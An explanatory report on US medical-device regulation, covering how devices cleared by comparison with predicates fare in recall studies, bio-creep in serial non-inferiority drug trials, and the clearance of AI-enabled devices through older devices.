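In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to study their mesh in patients. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. Eleven orders led to seven studies, none of which had reported results by March 2017. Nobody is now likely to find out how safe most of these products were.

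The FDA's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016) moved vaginal mesh for prolapse into Class III. The agency concluded that the mesh's safety and effectiveness had not been established, but declined to ban it because it saw possible benefits for some women with severe or recurrent prolapse. Manufacturers now had to apply for premarket approval, and the FDA wanted studies comparing mesh with native tissue repair, which uses the patient's own tissue. Native tissue repair therefore replaced earlier mesh as the baseline.

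In February 2019, the FDA's expert advisers also set a harder test, under which mesh should be more effective than native tissue repair after three years and comparably safe. That April, the FDA rejected the three remaining applications and ordered Boston Scientific and Coloplast to stop selling their products. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019) quoted the agency as wanting evidence that mesh "worked better than surgery without the use of mesh". The order did not cover incontinence slings or mesh placed through the abdomen, as the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG, 2025) explains.

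Boston Scientific (2019) protested that the decision would severely limit women's treatment options. The studies that the two companies had to finish later gave this argument some support, finding mesh and native tissue repair similarly safe and effective after three years. Healio's *Transvaginal mesh noninferior to native tissue repair for pelvic organ prolapse* (2022) reports one study that reached this conclusion, though that study did not assign patients to treatments at random. Mesh might therefore have passed a test that required it only to be at least as good as the alternative.

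The FDA kept to its decision because mesh can erode, a risk that surgery without mesh doesn't carry. Since the baseline for that risk was zero, the agency wanted mesh to offer an extra benefit in return. That is a defensible choice for a permanent implant, especially when the studies lasted just three years. The results also cover only the few products whose makers stayed long enough to finish the research, so they don't show that the many meshes that left the market were safe.

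### Chains that did no comparable harm

Researchers traced the ancestry of the ASR hip and vaginal mesh because these devices had already hurt patients. Cases chosen this way can show how a chain of predicates fails but not how often, and they make every unusual link look like a cause. Zargar and Carr's study is less prone to this problem because they began with every surgical mesh the FDA cleared over three years. They found that a typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations, and that 97% of the devices in the network descended from only six meshes sold before 1976. Almost every mesh has an untested ancestor, so having one cannot explain why some meshes injured patients and others did not. Twelve of the 74 new meshes with known predicates descended from one of the three recalled meshes on their list, but the study doesn't show that those twelve inherited the recalled mesh's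 flaw.

Defenders of the 510(k) process can fairly reply that most chains don't lead to failures like the ASR. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that companies had recalled 10.8% of cleared surgical mesh and related tissue products, and cites a similar rate for orthopaedic devices. The tension-free vaginal tape of 1998, an incontinence sling, descends from ProteGen, yet Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues (2017), in *Transvaginal mesh failure*, consider the evidence for such slings reassuring to some extent. Studies ordered by the FDA found that newer "mini-slings" worked about as well as traditional slings over three years and had similar complications. In that case, a comparison between two devices for the same condition in the same part of the body was a good guide.

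The recall figures probably make the record look better than it is, because many manufacturers of vaginal mesh stopped selling it instead, and Zargar and Carr note that withdrawing a flawed mesh rarely leads to a formal recall. A low average recall rate is also weak evidence that an unusual device is safe, such as one that combines old features for the first time or uses them in a new part of the body.

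## Recalls of devices cleared by comparison

The ASR hip and vaginal mesh are two families of devices out of thousands. To learn how devices cleared by comparison fare in general, researchers mostly count recalls, because the FDA publishes its recall records. Some studies compare 510(k) devices with devices that had premarket approval. Others test whether a new device is more likely to fail if its predicate has failed, which is directly relevant to choosing a baseline.

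### What a recall measures

In a recall, a company removes a device from the market or corrects a fault in it. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all started voluntarily by manufacturers. The FDA puts each recall into one of three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious injury or death. Class II means that any harm is probably temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is unlikely. Class III means that harm of any kind is unlikely. The FDA numbers its device classes in the opposite order, so Class I devices are the least risky.

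A recall shows that somebody noticed a fault and the company acted on it. In *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, an analysis for the Institute of Medicine, Maisel (2011) treats recalls as a stand-in for reliability and notes that a company may recall a device when the chance of malfunction or injury is below 1%. Manufacturing errors caused 28.8% of the recalls of 510(k) devices in Maisel's data, and design faults caused 28.4%. Reviewers who compare two designs can't foresee every error in a factory, and some recalls have nothing to do with the equivalence test. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* describes one such recall in 2024, of about 288,000 sutures, because a packaging machine had made holes in the packs.

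Some dangerous devices never appear in the recall record. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) mentions Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew without a formal recall, and laparoscopic morcellators, surgical tools that can spread cancerous cells inside the abdomen. A recall's class can also be misleading. The ASR hip recall was only Class II, yet it affected public health far more than the Class I recall of a surgical stapler that the FDA had cleared in the same year.

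Recalls can also come late. Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire for implanted defibrillators, three years after approval. By then the FDA had collected 679 reports about the lead, but they varied in quality, and the agency had not identified the problem among the many reports it receives about other devices. Kramer and colleagues conclude from such cases that recall rates alone cannot show whether a regulatory system works.

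### Why the share of recalls misleads

The most quoted figure on 510(k) recalls comes from *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011). The study covered 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in Class I, its most serious class. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval and eight (7%) had been exempt from review. Healio (2024) reports a similar share, 71.3%, for heart devices with Class I recalls from 2013 to 2022.

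Readers can infer little about safety from these shares without knowing how many devices took each route. Kramer and colleagues cite government figures which imply that the FDA cleared about 12,100 devices through the 510(k) process from 2003 to 2007 and granted about 170 original premarket approvals. If serious recalls had occurred at random among these devices, almost 99% would have involved 510(k) devices. Of the 101 recalled devices that took one of the two routes, 79% were 510(k) devices.

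Dubin and colleagues avoided this problem by following every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, recalled or not, until the end of 2019. They also accounted for how long each device had been on the market.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
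| Estimated risk of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated risk of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

They summarised the difference as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups experience an event over time. Devices with premarket approval had 2.74 times the hazard of a recall (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44) and 7.30 times the hazard of a Class I recall (4.39 to 12.13).

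### Why approved devices have more recalls

Premarket approval is meant for high-risk devices, so the higher recall rate among those devices doesn't mean that comparison makes devices safer. A fault in a pacemaker is more likely to lead to a Class I recall than a fault in a powered wheelchair, whatever evidence the FDA saw beforehand. The gap remains among heart devices alone, where 1.8% of 510(k) devices and 9.6% of devices with premarket approval had a Class I recall, but the riskiest heart devices also go to premarket approval.

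Once devices are on sale, the FDA also requires further studies of approved devices more often than of cleared ones. These additional studies should reveal more faults.

How devices are counted adds to the difference. A company that significantly changes a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, so the changed device counts as a new one. A company that changes an approved device files a supplement, and the FDA lists any resulting recall under the original approval. Earlier studies found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, so one approval can cover many versions, each with its own chance of a recall. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. A fair test of the two routes would need similar devices in both, but the law assigns devices to a route largely by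 risk.

Zuckerman (2011), in *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD*, testimony to a Senate committee, also made an argument that doesn't depend on how many devices took each route. She asked why the FDA would review a device as moderate-risk and later decide that its failure could kill. Abbott's glucose test strips went through the 510(k) process, though a false reading from one can lead a diabetic patient to a fatal mistake, and Abbott recalled 359 million of them in 2010. Her question is a good objection to how the FDA classifies devices, but it is less persuasive for faults that have little to do with a device's purpose. For example, Synthes recalled a bone putty in 2012 because it could catch fire during surgery.

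Researchers also disagreed about which devices to count. A Battelle Memorial Institute report funded by the industry association AdvaMed found serious recalls for 0.16% of 510(k) devices and 0.85% of approved ones. Zuckerman objected that Battelle had counted recalls only from 2005 but devices from 1998 onwards, including some that companies had already withdrawn or never sold. That makes both rates too low, although it doesn't explain why the rate for approved devices was five times as high.

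### Direct evidence does not prevent recalls

Premarket approval requires direct evidence, but many approved devices still have serious faults. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, August 2026) examines 193 such devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) had at least one Class I recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026).

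The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most recalls (71.7%) had causes that predated the device's sale, such as a design flaw. The faults were therefore often present during the FDA's review but became apparent only when more patients had used the device for longer.

Few features of a device or its trial predicted a recall. Class I recalls were more common among life-sustaining devices (23.3%) than among others (4.5%). They also affected 33.3% of devices whose main trial had no control group, compared with 6.3% of those whose trial had a control group that received another treatment at the same time. That supports including a comparison in trials, although 20 devices are too few to be conclusive. Every device in the study had premarket approval, so the study can't show whether 510(k) review would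 have missed more or fewer faults.

### Recalls of predicates and their descendants

Studies of predicates avoid some of these difficulties because all the devices they compare took the same route. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. The researchers used an algorithm to find each device's predicates in public documents, then tested whether features of the predicates were associated with the device's recall. By the end of 2020, companies had issued Class I or Class II recalls for 4,007 of the devices (11.4%).

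Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none, or roughly 20% compared with 11%. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.84 to 15.77 points, because only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, had such predicates. Even if the predicates caused the entire difference, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

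*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices with identified predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the original 156, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices with a recalled predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched controls (confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). The controls descended from products without recalls, according to ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*.

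The absolute increase in risk implied by this ratio depends on the controls' risk. If that was 0.9% over nine years, the average for 510(k) devices in Dubin and colleagues' study, the descendants' risk would be about 5.8%, or about five additional Class I recalls per hundred devices.

The true increase may be larger. Of the 104 recalled predicates, 50 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. If these descendants were all different devices, at least 50 of the 265 descendants (19%) had a Class I recall. Dividing 19% by 6.4 gives about 3% for the controls, a difference of about 16 recalls per hundred devices. Both estimates are rough, but either increase would matter to patients.

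### The number and age of predicates

Everhart and colleagues also found that an increase of one standard deviation in a device's number of predicates was associated with a 1.25 percentage point higher probability of recall. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) uses a similar sample of about 31,900 submissions, in which one standard deviation was about 2.4 predicates.

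One possible reason is that a new combination of familiar features can fail in a new way, as Ardaugh and colleagues saw in the ASR hip. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) gives this interpretation. Maisel saw the same pattern in earlier data and offers a different explanation. Submissions with many predicates often cover many products, such as a set of diagnostic tests, so each clearance includes more products that a company might have to recall. Maisel couldn't adjust for the number of products and therefore declined to conclude that multiple predicates are unsafe.

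Zhalechian and colleagues found that a device's recall probability was 0.78 percentage points lower when its newest predicate was one standard deviation (about 4.7 years) older. They suggest that a recent predicate may have undiscovered faults.

The timing of recalls makes this plausible. In Everhart and colleagues' sample, the newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average. Maisel's annual rates imply that about 6% of 510(k) devices have a recall by roughly that age, while Dubin and colleagues estimate that 12.6% have one within nine years. If these figures from different samples can be combined, about half of the devices recalled within nine years would not yet have been recalled at 3.6 years, and companies citing them as predicates at that age can't yet know about the fault.

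Another possible explanation is that some types of device change quickly and break often. A company that makes imaging software, for example, may have only recent predicates to choose from. In Dubin and colleagues' data, radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher risk of recall than orthopaedics. Companies had recalled 16.1% of radiology devices and 10.7% of orthopaedic ones.

### Why a predicate and its descendant might both fail

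A device and its predicate often share much more than the comparison in the submission. By law, they must have the same intended use, so a recalled predicate may simply belong to a type of device that companies often recall. In one study that Kramer and colleagues review, automated external defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 31 of 118 serious recalls. Recall rates can differ greatly between types of device even within a specialty. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found rates from 4.1% for lasers and other energy devices to 14.6% for implants and fixation hardware, though that last group had only 41 devices.

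Zhalechian and colleagues' results suggest that device type isn't the whole explanation. They trained a machine-learning model to predict recalls from information available when a company submits a device, including the device's specialty, product type and country of manufacture. Given one recalled device and one without a recall, the model assigned the higher risk to the recalled one about 76% of the time. Even though the model also had the device's type, the predicates' recalls, especially recent ones, were among its most useful predictors. However, the researchers grouped many less common product types together, so the model may not account for some differences between types.

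The same manufacturer may also have made both the new device and its predicate. A company that modifies its own device can often file a "Special" 510(k), and these made up 34.2% of recalled clearances in Maisel's data but 22.3% of those not recalled. If the old and new versions contain the same faulty battery, one fault can lead to two recalls. Flaws do sometimes pass down a chain of predicates, but two recalls don't prove it, because a fault that comes from a supplier or careless manufacturing would have been in the new device whichever predicate the company cited.

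Reporting habits can produce a link between recalls of a predicate and recalls of its descendant, even when the devices are as safe as others. In Zhalechian and colleagues' data, 11.8% of submissions from US manufacturers later had a recall, compared with 6.6% of those from elsewhere. The researchers suspect that inspections and the threat of lawsuits lead US companies to find and report more faults. A conscientious company may recall both a predicate and its descendant for problems that another company would leave unreported.

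Kadakia and colleagues used matching, which removes only differences that researchers can observe. A standard formula gives the minimum strength of a hidden factor that could explain their whole result as R + √(R × (R − 1)), where R is the risk ratio. For their ratio of 6.4, this is about 12. The factor would have to be at least 12 times as common among descendants of recalled predicates as among the controls, and also raise the risk of a Class I recall at least twelvefold. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 3.59, both figures would have to be nearly seven. Reporting habits alone are unlikely to have so strong an effect, but a shared faulty part might, because it can make a recall of both devices almost certain.

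### The FDA's reply and the published objections

The FDA responded to the two predicate studies by pointing to the small number of serious recalls. Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, quotes the agency's figure of "less than 150 over 5 years" and its request to consider this against the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the 510(k) process. Zuckerman replied that the studies had found "an ongoing problem, and one that is relatively easy to identify".

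Dividing the FDA's two numbers gives about 0.1%, but this compares five years of recalls with about forty years' worth of clearances at the current rate of roughly 3,000 a year. Dubin and colleagues' estimate of 0.9% over nine years is a better measure of a device's risk. It is still low, so the FDA was right that most 510(k) devices never have a Class I recall. But Kadakia and colleagues had found a group of devices with a much higher risk, and a low average doesn't refute that finding.

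Eric Henry, an adviser on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, made more specific objections, which Schmitt (2023) reports in *Expert*. He said that many recalls are routine corrections, after which a predicate may be perfectly safe to cite. A later change to the predicate may also have caused its recall, in which case the version that the new device copied never had the fault. Kadakia and colleagues answered the objection about routine corrections by studying only Class I recalls, as Henry acknowledged. Everhart and colleagues focused on ongoing recalls, which partly addresses the concern about problems that companies have already solved. But neither choice shows whether the new device has the fault that led to the predicate's recall. To find out, researchers would have to compare the causes of the two recalls case by case.

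A letter in JAMA in May 2023, *Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, pointed out how much Everhart and colleagues' analysis depended on their algorithm for identifying predicates. Randomly missed predicates would probably make a real link look weaker, but mistakes that were more common for certain types of device could create a false link. Zhalechian and colleagues also used text mining, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't rule out this kind of error.

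### Choosing a predicate

A new device is physically the same whichever predicate its maker names. If a company has already finished designing an infusion pump, replacing a recalled predicate in the submission with one that was never recalled won't make the pump safer. The switch may even remove a useful warning, since reviewers can learn from the recall which fault to look for. A ban on recalled predicates would improve safety only if it led companies to change their designs or test them against a higher standard.

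Recalls are more useful for deciding what to examine. Reviewers can act on a warning without knowing whether the higher risk comes from the design, the factory or the type of device. Zhalechian and colleagues propose that the FDA use a model's risk predictions to sort submissions into those it can accept or reject after a brief check and those that need a full expert review. They estimate that this would lower the recall rate by 32.9% and the FDA's workload by 40.5%. The estimate is based on past clearances, so it can't account for how companies would change their submissions once they knew how the model worked.

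When a predicate has been recalled, the cause matters more than the recall itself. This fits the FDA's 2023 draft guidance, which recommends that a company explain how its device deals with a predicate's known problem. A predicate with many years on the market also deserves some preference over a recent one with an equally clean record, which supports the FDA's decision not to treat old predicates as suspect.

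How closely a device resembles its predicate is harder to judge from these records. Zhalechian and colleagues found that a mismatch in specialty or product code was not among the 15 best predictors of recall. They caution that such broad categories may miss the design differences that matter. For example, comparing specialties would have revealed no problem with the ASR hip, because its predicates were all hip parts too.

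Even a perfect screen for predicates with ongoing recalls would miss most of the devices that are later recalled. About 6% of the devices in Everhart and colleagues' study cited a predicate that had an ongoing recall when the FDA cleared the new device. Even if all of those devices had the 20% recall probability of the worst group, they would account for only about a tenth of the recalled devices.

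## Drift in drug trials that compare new with old

Recalls can reveal a device that fails badly, but not a slow decline in which each new device is slightly worse than its predicate and none is bad enough to recall. Drug trials are better for studying this baseline drift because they measure the difference between a new treatment and an old one. Statisticians call the drift in these trials "bio-creep". D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan gave an early warning about it in *Non-inferiority trials* (2003), and later researchers simulated long series of trials to find out when it happens.

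### How a non-inferiority trial works

If a drug already prevents death or lasting harm, doctors can't ethically give trial patients a placebo instead. Companies therefore often run a non-inferiority trial, in which some patients receive the new drug and the rest receive the old one. Regulators may accept a slightly weaker drug if it costs less, has fewer side effects or is easier to take. The largest loss of benefit they will accept is called the non-inferiority margin.

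The FDA sets out the rule in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Let C be the benefit of the old drug, T the benefit of the new one and M the margin. The company calculates a 95% confidence interval for C − T, the amount by which the new drug is worse. The new drug passes if the upper end of that interval is below M:

observed difference + 1.96 × standard error < M

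Suppose an old drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo cures 60%, so the drug's benefit is 20 percentage points. The margin is 5 points. With about 1,350 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference in cure rates is about 1.5 points, and the new drug passes if its observed cure rate is no more than 2 points below the old drug's. In a much larger trial, the confidence interval for the new drug's shortfall might run from 1 to 4 points, and the new drug would pass despite being demonstrably worse than the old one. The FDA accepts this because the trial is meant to show that the new drug works, not that it works as well as the old one.

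The margin can't exceed the old drug's benefit over placebo, or a useless drug could pass. Regulators usually want a smaller margin that preserves part of the benefit, often half. But nobody in the trial receives a placebo, so the trial can't measure the old drug's benefit. The company has to assume the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials against placebo. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption, and Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, treats it as the most important challenge in designing such trials.

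The evidence behind the assumption can be very old. Testifying to FDA advisers for the consumer group Public Citizen, Floyd pointed out that essentially all trials of new antibiotics for community-acquired bacterial pneumonia over the previous two decades had been non-inferiority trials (*Issues in Clinical Trials of New Drugs for Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia*). *Overcoming "Biocreep" in Clinical Trials for Infectious Diseases* (Drug Discovery and Development, 2010) describes how the FDA used a 1937 study to estimate how patients fare without a modern antibiotic.

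### The worst case

Now suppose that each newly approved drug becomes the comparator for the next. Let B₀ be the benefit of the original drug and Bₖ the benefit of the drug approved k generations later. If the trials make no errors, each drug loses less than M against the one before it:

Bₖ > Bₖ₋₁ − M

Adding up these losses over k generations gives

Bₖ > B₀ − kM

The total loss can therefore come arbitrarily close to kM. If the original benefit is 20 points and the margin is 5, the benefit can fall to 15, 10, 5 and then 0 points. The fourth drug would cure 60% of patients, the same as a placebo, even though every trial in the chain had succeeded. A fifth drug could be worse than a placebo.

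The same arithmetic applies to risk. If a regulator accepts up to half a percentage point of extra risk with each new generation, a complication rate of 1% can reach 3% after four generations. Margins expressed as ratios multiply instead of adding. A review of heart trials, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, found that trials comparing stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often allowed ratios above 1.5. Four generations at 1.5 would multiply the original risk by about five.

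### Why the worst case is improbable

A drug that is exactly 5 points worse than its comparator has a 2.5% chance of passing, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval falls below the true difference 2.5% of the time. If four such drugs each had one trial, the chance that all four would pass would be 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million.

Drugs that are only slightly worse pass more easily. In the example trial, a drug that is 2 points worse passes about half the time. Ten of these drugs in a row would use up the original benefit, but the chance of that is roughly one in a thousand. Four in a row have about a 6% chance and would lower the cure rate from 80% to 72%, the same fall that Drug Discovery and Development uses to illustrate bio-creep in antibiotics. Losing part of the benefit is therefore a more realistic worry than losing all of it. Even the 6% figure assumes that every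 new drug is worse than the last, whereas some real candidates are better and would reverse the decline.

### What makes drift likely

The more candidates companies test, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. If they test 28 drugs that are all exactly at the margin, there is an even chance that at least one will pass. A regulator who looks only at the successful trial would see nothing wrong with it.

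A comparator that has stopped working well is more dangerous. Suppose bacteria have become resistant and the old drug's benefit has fallen from 20 points to 4, but the margin is still 5. A useless drug is then 4 points worse than the comparator, so its true effect is within the margin. It would pass the example trial about 10% of the time, and more often in a bigger trial. If the old drug's benefit had fallen to zero, the useless drug would pass about 90% of the time.

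Careless trials can have a similar effect. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in its 2025 draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* that trials that are poor at detecting differences make two treatments look more alike than they are. In an ordinary trial against placebo, this counts against the new drug, but in a non-inferiority trial it helps the drug pass. For example, if only 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

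*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to see how these causes work together. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with placebo, and the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one. Patients on placebo died or had another serious event at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. Each later drug had to preserve half the effect of the drug it was compared with. The researchers counted a drug as ineffective if the ratio of the placebo event rate to the drug's event rate was 1.10 or lower, and as harmful if it was below 1. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions.

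The table gives the highest rates they found across nine assumptions about the quality of new drugs, when each trial stopped after 100 events.

| Assumptions about the drugs | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Effects vary randomly from trial to trial | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Effects weaken steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
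| Effects weaken, and companies model new drugs on the current standard | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| As in the row above, but analysts ignore uncertainty about the comparator's effect | 44.0% | 35.9% |

Drift was rare when effects stayed constant, and larger trials nearly eliminated it. Increasing trial size to 500 events cut the highest rate of approving ineffective drugs from 6.0% to 1.0%. When effects weakened, the same increase lowered the rate only from 16.3% to 10.2%, because enrolling more patients doesn't correct a false assumption about the comparator.

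The fourth row is probably closest to how companies develop devices. In those simulations, a typical new drug was about as good as the current standard or somewhat worse, so the quality of new candidates fell with the standard. In one such case, 23.3% of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug, compared with none when the average quality of new candidates stayed fixed.

Odem-Davis and Fleming reached a less reassuring conclusion in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015), finding that the risk may be great even when the comparator's effect is constant. The two teams disagree partly because they define failure differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's main results count drugs with almost no effect as failures, while Odem-Davis and Fleming count any drug that keeps too little of the comparator's effect. A pneumonia antibiotic with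 40% of the best drug's benefit would fail by the second definition but might well count as effective by the first. For a disease that kills, the stricter definition seems right, since patients could have had the better drug.

The two papers also differ on how much the choice of comparator matters. Everson-Stewart and Emerson compared two rules, one that picked the approved drug with the highest estimated effect and another that picked the drug against which an ineffective new drug was most likely to succeed. The results were nearly the same, because nobody knows the drugs' true effects, so a company can't easily find the weakest comparator. But neither rule always picks the newest drug, and always picking it produces the worst case. Odem-Davis and Fleming list the choice of comparator among the causes of drift and recommend using the best available treatment.

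### Whether drift has happened

There is little direct evidence of drift among approved drugs. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins investigators choose don't prevent an average decline in treatment effects. It suggests that some investigators set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. Such margins could allow drift, but the study doesn't prove that it has occurred.

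*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found many trials that accepted a possible loss of effectiveness with no clear advantage in return. One example is bioresorbable scaffolds, heart stents that the body gradually absorbs. These were supposed to cause fewer late blood clots and let patients stop taking anti-clotting drugs sooner. Several trials found the scaffolds non-inferior on early clots, but the expected advantages did not materialize. A chain of new-versus-old comparisons would start to decline in this way, with one generation that risks being less effective and offers no benefit to make up for it.

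The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because researchers would need a new placebo comparison to measure the total loss of effectiveness, and non-inferiority trials exist because such comparisons are often unethical. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on preventing migraine, argues that the risk is real for a recent class of several similar drugs, because small losses from one drug to the next could go unnoticed.

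### Choosing a better comparator

The simplest remedy is to compare every new drug with the original. The loss then can't exceed M, however many generations pass. But if later drugs are much better than the original, this rule allows a company to give up most of the improvement.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. An update passed if it was within 5 points of the version it was compared with on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and better on at least one of them. In one scenario, each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. In another, updates improved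 the software at first, then alternately worsened and improved it.

| Comparator for each update | Final sensitivity when updates gradually worsen (78.8% at the start) | Final sensitivity when updates improve, then fluctuate (69.7% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with every approved version did well in both scenarios. It was slower to approve good updates when each one was a big improvement, and average sensitivity over that run was 75.3%, versus 77.1% when updates were compared with the latest approved version. The method worked poorly when patients changed so much that different versions were better in different periods. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could fully review the software every couple of years and let an automatic rule handle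 updates in between.

Researchers can avoid the chain of comparisons when the candidates all exist at the same time. To find the shortest effective course of a drug, they might test 12 weeks against 16, then 8 against 12, and lose a little effectiveness each time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the durations in one trial.

### Limiting the total loss

A margin that preserves half of the comparator's benefit keeps a new drug from losing all of it, but still allows drift if each new drug becomes the next comparator. The 20-point benefit could fall to 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 points. To stop this, regulators have to base the margin on the original drug's benefit over placebo. *A victim of its own progress* proposes roughly this for migraine drugs.

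They could also set an absolute minimum. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, consider cabotegravir, an injection that prevents an estimated 92.8% of HIV infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa. The infection rate on the drug is therefore 0.072 times the rate on placebo. Statisticians measure the effect on a logarithmic scale, so preserving half of it means taking the square root of 0.072, which is 0.268. A new drug would then have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections, which the researchers worry would rule out useful drugs. They propose requiring 30% instead, the minimum in earlier placebo trials.

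The absolute limit of 30% is much easier for the first new drug to meet, but it doesn't fall over time. If each generation preserved only half of the previous drug's effect, the comparative requirement would drop from 73.2% to 48.2% and then to 28.0%, making it weaker than the absolute limit by the third generation. Both criteria still depend on constancy, because without a placebo group, researchers can only infer how many infections the drug prevents.

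Occasionally including a placebo group lets researchers measure the old drug's benefit directly instead of assuming it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) considers a trial with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo scientifically ideal. It thinks such a trial may be ethical when a disease is temporary or progresses slowly and a limited period on placebo does no lasting harm. These conditions exclude many of the diseases for which drift would matter most. If a placebo is impossible and the old drug's effect is in doubt, a company may have to show that its new drug is better than the old one.

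### Comparisons without a margin

Most 510(k) submissions have neither a numerical margin nor a clinical trial to apply one to. *Through the looking glass* calls drift among devices "technocreep". Nobody can calculate kM for a chain of predicates without a value for M. The FDA could still require a comparison with the original device, but the permitted loss would then depend on how reviewers judge similarity. Choosing the best available device requires a shared measure of performance but no margin. A rule that preserves half of the original benefit requires numbers for both the benefit and the loss.

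A trial that compares a device with treatment without it needs no margin if the device must do better. The FDA eventually demanded this kind of evidence for vaginal mesh, which had to be compared with surgery using the patient's own tissue. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* recommends superiority trials when no well-established standard treatment exists. An AI system for an unprecedented task would also have no established standard to be compared with, so its developer could compare results with the system on and off, at least for harms common enough to measure.

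Later versions could then be compared with the first, but errors in the first test would carry over. In one of their simulations with weakening effects, Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined the chains of trials that led to approval of an ineffective drug. The first trial in those chains estimated, on average, that patients on placebo had events at about 1.9 times the rate of patients on the drug. The average estimate in the other chains was about 1.7, and the true figure was about 1.5. The first ineffective drug typically appeared in the ninth trial, by which time nobody would have thought to recheck the first trial.

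## AI medical devices cleared through older devices

Nearly all AI medical devices authorized in the US were cleared by comparison with an earlier device. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo classifications and 21 were premarket approvals. New entries rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) puts device approvals of all kinds at about 950 a quarter, so AI-enabled devices now make up roughly one in eleven.

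About three-quarters of the entries are in radiology. Some are programs that look for signs of disease in a scan, and others are scanners that use AI, for example to reduce image noise. Performance could decline from one device to the next, as it can in a series of drug trials. The task can also change along a chain of clearances, until the newest device does something the oldest never did.

### When the predicate has no AI

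In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA (2025) says that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use. The AI device must pass the same equivalence test as other devices, which includes not raising different questions of safety and effectiveness.

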